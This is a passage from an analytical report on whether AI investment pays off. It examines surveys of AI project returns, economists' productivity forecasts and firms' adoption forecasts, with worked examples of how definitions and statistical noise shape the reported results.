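|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2025 | Human-resources leaders | Significant business value from AI tools | 88% |
| Gartner, October 2025 | AI initiatives | Measurable returns | 80% |
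| Gartner, March 2026 | Managers | As much improvement in their team's work as they expected | 55% |
| Gartner, October 2026 | Chief executives | An easy way to demonstrate financial returns to stakeholders | 44% |

The chief executives' answer isn't evidence that AI failed at all, because a company can earn a return that it struggles to prove.

A Gartner (2026) survey is better documented. It ran from January to April 2026 and covered 1,303 respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22% had spread AI across several business units or put it first in their strategy. Gartner treats this low share as a lack of success, but a firm that makes good money from AI in one department would fall in the other 78%.

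According to the same release, "high performers" had positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Gartner defines high performers as companies that track returns constantly and regularly stop or defund weak projects, and stopping weak projects can raise the percentage by itself. Suppose a company starts 100 projects, 60 make money, and it stops 26 of the other 40. If the stopped projects aren't counted, 60 of the remaining 74 are profitable, which is 81%. Stopping weak projects early saves money but doesn't improve the rest. TechInformed adds that Gartner doesn't define how large a return has to be to count as positive.

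The release also reports that 44% of the executives pursued AI code generation and that 23% reported positive returns from it, but it doesn't make clear which group the 23% is a share of. The success rate among those who pursued it was about half if the 23% refers to all the executives, but only 23% if it refers to those who pursued it.

### McKinsey's 37%

McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, sets a much lower bar by counting any contribution to operating profit, however small. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), it surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted their answers by each country's contribution to world output. Of the respondents, 37% said AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a common measure of operating profit.

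The 37% is a share of respondents, not companies, and some of them were poorly placed to judge AI's effect on company profit. Among those who used AI in their own jobs, 28% were middle managers or individual staff, few of whom can see that effect. The answers from the remaining 63% of all respondents don't all indicate failure either, because McKinsey reports that some respondents who saw no effect on company profit still saw savings in particular departments. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% reported lower costs, mostly by 10% or less.

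Journalists presented the 37% in opposite ways. Estrada (2026) wrote in *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets* that "just 37%" saw a "meaningful impact", although McKinsey had asked about any impact. IT Pro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* described AI as "finally paying off", although the share was the same as a year earlier.

Only 6% of McKinsey's respondents both attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its value significant. A worthwhile project can miss that threshold. Suppose the example firm with 1,000 office staff has an EBIT of $30 million, and its assistant delivers $1.9 million a year instead of the forecast $5 million. After licence costs, the yearly gain is $1.4 million, or 4.7% of EBIT. The benefit is 62% below forecast and the firm falls outside McKinsey's top group, but the project has an NPV of $2.3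 million.

McKinsey's survey also contains something rare, a forecast about AI whose period has ended. In mid-2025 respondents predicted how AI would change their organisation's total staff over the next year, and in 2026 McKinsey asked what had happened:

| Effect of AI on total staff | Forecast in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% |
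| Increase | 13% | 8% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% |

The share of organisations that cut staff because of AI was less than half what respondents had predicted, even though employers control their own hiring. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in the sample doesn't explain the gap. Respondents also overestimated how many organisations would add staff, so they expected too much change in both directions. Some firms may have postponed their cuts. In 2026, the share of respondents predicting a decrease in staff over the following year rose to 39%.

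### Deloitte's comparison with expectations

Deloitte China, a consultancy that sells help with AI, and a research centre at the University of Hong Kong surveyed 205 executives in China. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports that returns fell short of expectations for 49% of them, but doesn't state the period the returns cover. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about seven percentage points either way.

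Companies mostly expected a return on investment (ROI) of 10% to 25%, while actual returns were more often below 10%. This sounds like a huge shortfall, but ROI exaggerates the error in the benefits. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and the firm expects an ROI of 17.5%, so it forecasts benefits of $117,500. If the ROI turns out to be 5%, the benefits were $105,000:

benefit shortfall = 1 − 105,000 / 117,500 = 11%

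An 11% error in the benefits has cut the return by more than two thirds. A firm with such a thin margin needs 85% of its forecast benefit to break even, while the example firm needs 26%. So if Deloitte's respondents calculated ROI in the usual way, their benefit forecasts may have been fairly accurate, but their projects left little room for error.

It is unclear how the 49% of companies that reported disappointing returns calculated them, because 60% of the sample had no systematic way to measure AI's value. These shares add up to 109%, so at least 9% of the sample must be in both groups, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Firms in both groups may have had little more than an impression of both their expected and actual returns.

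### One hundred projects, three failure rates

The following example shows how much the definition matters. A group of firms runs 100 AI projects, each of which costs $1 million and has a business case that forecasts $2 million in benefits over its life:

| Projects | What happened | Benefit of each ($m) | Total benefit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Beat the forecast, and profits visibly rose within six months | 4.0 | 20 |
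| 35 | Met the forecast, but later or without a visible effect on profits | 2.0 | 70 |
| 40 | Earned more than they cost but missed the forecast | 1.4 | 56 |
| 20 | Lost money | 0.3 | 6 |
| 100 | | | 152 |

A researcher who counts a project as failed if it has no measurable effect on profits after six months will report a 95% failure rate. One who counts projects that fell short of their business cases will report 60%, and one who counts projects that lost money will report 20%. All three rates are correct. The firms spent $100 million and gained $152 million, so the projects paid off as a group, although their benefits were 24% below forecast. Nobody could work out that shortfall from the failure rates, because they don't measure how much each project gained or lost.

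Real surveys differ in the same way. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the research and advisory company ISG, found that half of AI initiatives achieved the efficiency their owners expected but only one in four achieved the expected return on growth, so the failure rate is 50% or 75% depending on the goal. In NVIDIA's *State of AI Report 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents said AI had helped to cut annual costs. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI, so it has a reason to publish good news, while consultancies can use bad news to sell their services. But the 87% doesn't strictly contradict Gartner's 3%, because a firm that hoped to cut costs by 5% and managed 1% would count as a success in NVIDIA's survey and a failure in Gartner's.

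Counting firms instead of projects also raises the reported failure rate. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects. If each firm runs ten independent projects and abandons each with a probability of 7%, 52% of firms will have abandoned at least one (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Abandoning a project can also be the right decision.

Surveys with similar questions produce closer results. According to TechSpot, 56% of the 4,454 chief executives in a PwC survey published in January 2026 had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI. The remaining 44% is close to McKinsey's 37%. Only 11% of firms in the central-bank surveys reported an effect on sales per employee, but that measure is narrower because it leaves out savings on anything other than staff.

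### Firms that never measured

Many firms can't say whether their AI projects succeeded. *Enterprises report AI maturity but struggle to show ROI* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 500 technical decision-makers by Komprise, a data-management software company. Across five areas, an average of 28% had quantified their return on AI, ranging from 21% for operational savings to 38% for customer service. The share that had measured a return in at least one area must therefore be at least 38%, and could be much higher if different firms measured different areas. Komprise blames the low numbers on poorly organised data, which is the problem its software addresses.

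Some firms don't know what their AI costs either. In Gartner's survey of 1,303 respondents, about 11% of organisations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. TechInformed cites a KPMG survey of 204 American business leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, in which only 26% had a full, real-time view of their AI running costs.

Unmeasured projects can make a reported failure rate too high or too low. Suppose 28 of 100 firms have measured their return and 20 of those found a gain. A publisher can report that 20% of firms have a proven return, which implies an 80% failure rate but counts the 72 firms that haven't measured as failures. If the publisher instead reports that 71% of the firms that measured found a gain, the implied failure rate is 29%. That is probably too low, because managers are more likely to measure a project that seems to be going well.

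### Whether returns are improving

Deloitte found in November 2026 that some firms were at last seeing a return on their AI investment but still lacked insight into what works (reported in Hale, 2026, *The progress is real*). ISG found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production in 2025, twice the 2024 share. This increase shows that more projects are getting past the pilot stage, but it doesn't show that more are paying off.

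McKinsey's results are less encouraging. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI rose from 38% to 44%, but the share reporting any effect on EBIT stayed at about 37%, and the share reporting a large effect stayed at about 6%. Newly expanded projects may not have had time to raise earnings, or the extra use may be worth little. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't follow individual projects. McKinsey's figures for departments can't show the trend either, because it changed the way it asked about them in 2026.

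High performers in McKinsey's survey were about three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned their work around AI. This fits the history of electric motors, but McKinsey chose the group by its results and then looked for common habits. The group had only 92 respondents, and companies that already profit from AI may find it easier to justify a redesign.

No public dataset seems to match AI business cases with audited results. These surveys all rely on what respondents say about their own organisations, and none checks the original forecast. Company auditors examine a firm's accounts as a whole, not whether one project delivered its promised savings. Governments are the most likely source of such data, since their officials already write business cases and public auditors can inspect both the forecast and the outcome.

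## Forecasts for the whole economy and the productivity statistics

Surveys of AI projects depend on what managers say about their own firms. National statistics could provide an independent check, because they measure output and working hours whether or not anyone credits AI. But most of the gains economists forecast for the United States are smaller than the ordinary year-to-year swings in productivity, so the forecasts are hard to check even though they differ by a factor of ten or more.

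### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, the whole economy's TFP rises by the task's share of GDP multiplied by the cost saving:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of GDP × cost saving)

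Suppose a country spends $5 of every $100 of GDP on processing invoices, and AI cuts that cost by 20%. The country can process the same invoices for $4 and spend the other $1 on something else, so it can produce 1% more in total.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers that Acemoglu multiplies:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The forecast assumes that 20% of GDP comes from tasks AI could affect and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy. It also assumes that AI saves 27% of labour costs on the automated tasks. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of those tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.

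The weakest input is probably the 23% profitable share. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, it comes from a study of computer vision, or software that recognises images. A firm that wants to inspect its products by camera usually has to pay for its own system, while the example firm with 1,000 office staff can rent a chat assistant for $500 per person a year. The profitable share could therefore be well above 23% for language tasks.

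Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is probably too high. The 27% comes from experiments on tasks such as drafting text and answering customers, where it is fairly easy to tell a good result from a bad one. He expects smaller savings on harder tasks, which lowers his estimate to 0.53%. In Fortune (2024), he also ruled out large gains in physical work, such as building, cleaning and crafts, and in jobs that depend on personal contact, such as psychiatry.

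The theorem is accurate only for small changes. If AI cut the cost of a tenth of the economy's work by 80%, the theorem would give a gain of 8%. The exact gain would be 8.7% if people kept buying everything in the same proportions, and about 17% if they bought so much more of the cheaper work that it still took a tenth of their spending. With Acemoglu's inputs, the same two assumptions give 0.67% and 0.72%, so the approximation hardly affects his result.

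His formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Babina and colleagues found that companies that hired AI specialists grew mainly through new products, and a calculation of savings on existing tasks would not count that growth.

### Where the larger forecasts come from

In 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the formula Acemoglu used and got a gain ten times as large. None of their inputs is more than about three times his, but the formula multiplies the inputs together.

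Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use similar inputs for three scenarios that run to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. The table uses the MIT Stone Center's comparison:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
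| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of them where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% in six years | 3.1% in six years | 13.4% in six years |

The scenarios measure savings in logarithms, so multiplying their percentages gives slightly less than the gains shown. The modest scenario has almost the same total gain as Acemoglu's forecast but reaches it in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Since TFP rises by only about 2% a year on average over the six years, most of the growth must come near the end.

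Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could do about a quarter of current American work. About 7% of workers would lose their jobs to it, 63% would work alongside it and 30% would see no effect. They assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs and that people would put freed time to productive use. On those assumptions, labour productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, starting once adoption is widespread.

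A gain of 1.5 points a year adds up to 16% over ten years. To get there through time savings alone, workers would need to produce the same output in 14% less time, which is more than half of the quarter of work that Briggs and Kodnani think AI could do. The equivalent figure for Acemoglu is 1.2% (4.6% of tasks times a 27% saving). The disagreement is therefore more about how much AI will be used within ten years than about how much time it saves on each task.

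Some people in the AI industry expect much faster economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) list forecasts of 10% to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and of 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline of 4% to 5% is still roughly double recent American growth.

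A calculation like Acemoglu's shows why even very capable AI may not produce double-digit annual growth. Suppose AI did a fifth of the economy's work at no cost, and people kept buying everything in the same proportions. Output would rise by 25% once, because the other four fifths of the work would still need as many people and machines per unit of output. Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3% a year. Faster growth would require AI to do much more of the work or to speed up invention.

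### The forecasts on one scale

Acemoglu forecasts TFP, while Briggs and Kodnani forecast labour productivity (output per hour), which also rises when workers get more equipment:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + capital's share × growth in capital per hour

If AI makes firms more productive, they usually invest more as well. Suppose that capital per hour eventually grows as fast as output per hour. The equation then simplifies to:

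labour productivity growth = TFP growth / labour's share

With a labour share of 60%, Acemoglu's 0.07% a year in TFP becomes about 0.11% in labour productivity. Converting in the other direction, Goldman's 1.5 points become 0.9 points of TFP. The table converts each forecast in the same way:

| Forecast | Made in | Published as | TFP (points a year) | Labour productivity (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
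| Acemoglu | 2024 | TFP | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Modest scenario | 2026 | TFP | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Executives in four countries | Winter 2025–26 | Sales per employee | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Substantial scenario | 2026 | TFP | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | TFP | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Labour productivity | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Extreme scenario | 2026 | TFP | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Goldman's published figure is about 23 times Acemoglu's, but about 14 times when both are put on the same measure. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) similarly compares Acemoglu's 0.06 points a year with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and puts them roughly 16 times apart. Anthropic's range, unlike Acemoglu's figure, is for labour productivity, so on a common measure it is 6 to 16 times as large.

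These conversions are rough. Investment takes years to catch up, so the labour productivity figures are probably too high for the scenarios, which last only six years. The executives forecast sales, which can rise without any change in the value a firm adds.

### What agents change

Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and the Goldman economists made their forecasts before AI agents came into wide use. Goldman's forecast depended on better tools, because the chatbots of 2023 could not do a quarter of American work. Acemoglu reached his low figure by assuming that ten years of improvements will make little difference to how much work AI can profitably do. The substantial and extreme scenarios of 2026 depend directly on agents. The executives answered while agents were spreading.

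According to MIT News, Acemoglu told the Washington Post that there was "an acceleration" in AI around the start of 2026 and that agentic models were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He has not raised his forecast to match. In April 2026 he said that widespread automation would not happen in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In July he wrote that AI would fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years, according to a Chinese translation of his essay (Huxiu, 2026, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*).

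His essay gives speech recognition as a precedent. In 1997 the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate, but consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. So a capable tool can go largely unused, though this is only one product, and chatbots gained users far faster.

If agents doubled the profitable share from 23% to 46%, his formula would give a ten-year gain of 1.3%. If they also doubled the cost saving, the gain would be 2.7%, or about 0.4 points a year of labour productivity, which is close to the executives' forecast. To reach Goldman's figure, the product of the inputs would have to be about 14 times as large.

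### Growth from building data centres

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it profitably, so growth from construction is a poor measure of the payoff from using AI.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He reasoned that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have replaced about half of AI's contribution. The 92% also includes imported chips, which don't add to GDP.

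In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) makes a fuller estimate using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, leaving about 0.3% of GDP produced at home. In the simulation, GDP is also about 0.3% higher than it would have been. It rises no further because the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back other investment such as housing.

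Rising share prices make households richer, and they spend more. Including that effect, Furman estimates that AI has raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If the construction boom and the share gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year. University of Hawaiʻi News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) similarly concludes that growth would be slower without AI but the country would not be in recession. Furman stresses that his figures come from a single model. They depend heavily on the import share, and he thinks the true share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller.

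The construction boom can also raise measured productivity. In Furman's simulation, the buildout alone raises GDP by 0.3% and lowers unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. If working hours rose only in line with employment, output per hour would be about 0.2% higher even if no firm used AI. Acemoglu's forecast implies about the same gain from using AI over the two years since the boom began. A rise of that size in the statistics would therefore not show whether AI was benefiting the firms that use it.

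### What the productivity figures show so far

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's long-awaited productivity gains had arrived. According to SmarterX's *A Stanford Economist Says the AI Productivity Surge Has Arrived*, he cited productivity growth of 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Statisticians had also cut their estimate of job growth by 403,000, while output stayed strong. Ma describes this as a move into the "harvest phase" of the productivity J-curve (*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, 2026).

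Other analysts interpret the 2025 figures differently. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates productivity growth at about 1.9% for the year, slightly below the long-run average. It adds that output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so such a gap is not unusual. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from growth of about 2.5% and finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for changes in working hours or for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment.

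The difference between 2.7% and 1.9% is more than half of the effect Goldman forecast. The 403,000 jobs were about a quarter of a percent of American payrolls, so the revision alone raised measured output per worker by more than Acemoglu forecast AI would add in two years.

The most careful review so far is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) published in November. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small, and they attribute the recent pickup in that growth mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They also find little overall effect on the labour market, though there are some effects on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. This is evidence against crediting AI with the whole pickup, but it doesn't rule out a small gain. The researchers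 finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it misses any gains from the second half of the year.

Despite the small effect, Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They point out that most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports Furman's estimate that AI may have added about 0.5 points in total to productivity since the end of 2019. If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the gain is about 0.14 points a year, slightly above Acemoglu's forecast and within the Bank of England's range of 0.1 to 0.2 points for British firms. All three figures are judgements or forecasts rather than direct measurements.

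Furman is more optimistic about the future and expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. He thinks that perhaps 10% of firms have already made large gains, that most have yet to use AI seriously, and that some have become less productive because they are paying staff to experiment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen in 2026.

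In a July 2026 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Acharya and colleagues found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors. National productivity figures show no clear matching effect. Managers have a motive to mention AI when investors reward it, so the rise in mentions is weak evidence of productivity gains.

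### Why the statistics miss some gains

Company accounts can understate the gains from AI when firms pass their savings on to customers through lower prices. National figures correct for this because statisticians adjust for the price change and so count the extra goods as output. The figures also exclude gains that one firm makes at a rival's expense, because the rival's loss cancels them out.

Other gains do not appear in the statistics. The main US measure of business productivity excludes government, so it would not include time that civil servants saved with an AI office assistant. GDP does not count the benefit people get from using a free chatbot at home. Firms' spending on redesigning their work mostly goes unrecorded, which lowers measured productivity early in the J-curve.

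Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the programs now include AI features. If statisticians treat that rise as inflation when customers are getting better software, they will understate output. The statistics would still capture buyers' gains if the software helped them produce more.

### What size of effect could show up, and when

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, asks at what point one could be confident that underlying productivity growth had changed. The answer depends on how much growth normally varies. Suppose that annual growth in US labour productivity has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, that each year's variation is independent, and that economists know what growth would have been without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of statistical confidence, they need

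years of data = (2.8 × 1.5 / effect in points a year)²

The table counts from the start of 2024. The last column assumes that adjusting for hours and for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment could halve the noise:

| Effect (points a year) | Similar forecast | Years needed | Detectable by | Detectable by, with half the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Extreme scenario | 1.4 | 2025 | 2024 |
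| 1.5 | Goldman Sachs | 8 | End of 2031 | End of 2025 |
| 0.85 | Substantial scenario | 24 | Late 2040s | Early 2030 |
| 0.5 | Executives | 71 | 2090s | Early 2040s |
| 0.11 | Acemoglu | About 1,460 | Never in practice | Never in practice |

If a gain as large as Goldman forecast had begun in 2024, the adjusted figures might already show it, but CSIS found no such boom. This is some evidence that the gain hasn't begun. It doesn't refute Goldman's forecast, whose ten years start only after widespread adoption, or the extreme scenario, in which most of the growth comes towards 2030.

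Even these dates are probably too early. Economists don't know what growth would have been without AI, and the underlying rate has changed before, in 1995 and after 2004. Over ten years, chance alone could move average growth by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction, which could decide Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon about growth in the 2020s.

A rise in productivity growth is also easier to detect than to explain. The 1995 revival was about as large as the one Goldman forecast, and eight years later economists had still not settled its cause.

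Comparing industries could give an answer sooner. If AI raised output per hour by 5% in industries that make up a fifth of the economy and had no effect elsewhere, the national gain would be 1%, but output per hour in those industries would rise 5% relative to the rest. Figures for single industries are noisier than the national total, and the industries that use AI most, such as software, were often growing quickly before they had it. Researchers would have to compare each industry's growth with its own earlier trend and leave out those that build data centres or sell AI.

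## What payoff errors mean for forecasts of adoption speed

Firms decide whether to adopt AI before they know what it will earn them, so errors in payoff forecasts change how fast it spreads. Adoption forecasts are easier to check than payoff forecasts, because a statistical office can ask firms about their plans and then ask six months later what they did. The target dates of several adoption forecasts have already passed.

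### The S-curve

The share of firms using a new technology often rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when few non-users remain. The logistic curve describes this shape:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

F is the share of firms using the technology at time t, K is the highest share it will ever reach, b sets the speed, and m is the date when the share reaches half of K. The usual explanation is imitation. Growth is fastest in the middle, when there are many users to copy and many firms left to copy them. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use for new products, adds firms that adopt without copying anyone:

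growth in F per year = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

Here p measures how strongly the technology itself attracts new users, and q measures how strongly existing users attract them. If p is 0.01, q is 0.4 and 20% of firms already use the technology, the share of firms using it grows by 7.2 percentage points a year, and eight ninths of the new users adopt it because other firms have.

Early data provide very little information about the ceiling, the share of firms that will eventually use AI. K. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces US Census Bureau figures, puts AI use at 17.8% of American firms in mid-December 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Curves with ceilings of 100% and 50% both fit these two points, and they differ by only 0.1 percentage points in late June 2026. By October 2030, the curve with the 100% ceiling reaches 71% and the other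 reaches 47%.

Neither formula includes the payoff. A firm in these models may copy a neighbour whose AI project lost money.

### Adopting when the payoff looks large enough

In a threshold model, a firm adopts once its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If true benefits follow the normal distribution across firms, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every firm overestimates its benefit by e, then

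share adopting = 1 − Φ((c − e − μ) / σ)

where c is the cost and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The example firm with 1,000 office staff breaks even if its assistant is worth 1.3% of payroll a year. Licences account for 0.5 points of that and the roll-out for the other 0.8. Suppose all firms face these costs, the roll-out gets cheaper by 0.1 points a year, and true benefits average 0.5% of payroll with a standard deviation of one point. In the last two columns, firms overestimate the benefit until year 3, when they learn the truth:

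| Year | Cost (% of payroll) | Share using AI, accurate forecasts | Benefit overestimated by 0.5 points | Benefit overestimated by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 21% | 38% | 58% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 24% | 42% | 62% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 34% | 42% | 50% |

An overestimate of half a point nearly doubles adoption in the first year, and almost half of those adopters will never recover what they spent. No firm quits in year 3, however, because they have already paid for the roll-out and the assistant is still worth more than its licence fee to every firm that bought it. Adoption stops growing until after year 7, because the firms that would have joined later, as costs fell, have already done so. Adoption falls only with the larger overestimate, when 12% of firms discover that the assistant is worth less than its licence fee.

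A steady adoption rate is therefore poor evidence that payoffs met the forecasts. Real firms would learn at different times, which would smooth the jumps in the table, and a disappointed firm might also discourage its neighbours from adopting.

Random errors can speed up adoption even when firms' estimates are right on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of one point and firms take their estimates at face value, 29% adopt in year 1 instead of 21%. As with approved projects, the firms that overestimate the payoff are the ones that go ahead.

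### An experiment on expectations

The threshold model assumes that a higher expected payoff causes adoption. In *Firms' AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2024) registered an experiment in Germany to test this. The plan was to divide about 6,000 firms at random into three groups in June 2024. One group would read about recent studies that had found substantial productivity gains from generative AI, another would learn how many firms in its own industry used AI, and the third would receive no information.

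In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025), both kinds of information raised firms' expectations of AI's productivity potential, even among firms that were already optimistic. Among firms whose respondent had a lot of decision-making authority, those that had received information were more likely to use AI a year later. Because the information was randomly assigned, this is much better evidence than the usual finding that optimistic firms adopt more. An effect across the whole sample would have been stronger evidence, although a survey answer is likely to matter most where the respondent can act on it.

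In the threshold model, raising every firm's expected benefit by only 0.1% of payroll lifts first-year adoption from 21% to 24%. Even with accurate information, managers can overestimate the benefit if they apply results from well-suited tasks to a whole firm. A persuasive forecast of large gains can therefore bring about the adoption it predicts even if firms don't realise the gains.

### How firms' adoption forecasts turned out

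The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to within six months. In late 2023, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported that 6.5% planned to. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, gives growth figures which imply that only about 5.7% were using AI by September 2024. The later forecasts did better:

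| Forecast made | Expected share using AI within six months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6.5% | About 5.7% in September 2024 |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | In line by the end of June 2025 |
| December 2025 | 21% | 20.6% in mid-June 2026, 21.7% two weeks later |
| December 2025 to early May 2026 | Between 20% and 23% | 24.6% in early October 2026, 25.0% on 1 November |

The 21% forecast in December 2025 was almost exactly right, but those made in the following months were too low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 23% as the highest expected rate up to early May, and actual use had passed that by late August.

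The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' predictions were within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Two points is a small error when a fifth of firms use AI, but it was half the total when 4% did. A fairer test is whether firms beat a forecast of no change. Their December 2025 predictions missed the mid-June figure by 0.4 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.8. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months. It grew by 14%, so a forecast of no change would have been about as accurate.

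Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, describe a learning curve in which adoption ran slower than firms expected, then faster, then close to expectations. The low forecasts of spring 2026 suggest that firms are still learning. Still, firms' plans have been useful at turning points. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, found that the share of firms planning to use AI began climbing in August 2024, while use was still on its old trend. Use sped up about six months later, which an S-curve fitted to past use would have missed.

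The forecast total can also be correct when individual firms' forecasts are wrong. Suppose 18 of 100 firms use AI and three more plan to. If one of the three goes ahead, four firms with no plans adopt anyway, and two users quit, the total is 21, as forecast. The Census Bureau surveys each firm in its sample every 12 weeks, so it could compare each firm's plan with its answer 24 weeks later.

### Underestimating adoption while overestimating payoff

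In Britain, Yotzov and colleagues found that the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% the following winter, or about 13 points a year. Across their four countries, executives expected use to rise from 69% to 75% over the next three years. At the British pace, that rise would take under six months. The forecast therefore looks low, although the 75% is an average that may not match what British firms expect, and the remaining non-users are probably the firms with the least to gain.

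So far we can test whether firms underestimated adoption, but not whether they overestimated payoff, because the three-year payoff forecasts are not yet due. The nearest evidence is McKinsey's finding that more than twice as many respondents predicted AI-related staff cuts as later reported them, but those were different firms.

Highfill and Samuels also compared early adopters' reasons for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with their industries' later results. TechInformed reports that productivity grew faster in industries where these firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. In industries where they had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. But only 3.2% of American businesses used AI in 2018, too few to affect most industries' figures, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether those firms got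 what they wanted.

The two errors can easily occur together because adoption depends on cost as well as benefit. In the threshold model, if firms' average expected benefit falls from 0.5% to 0.2% of payroll while the cost falls from 1.3% to 0.8%, the share adopting rises from 21% to 27%.

### Why counts of AI users differ more than tenfold

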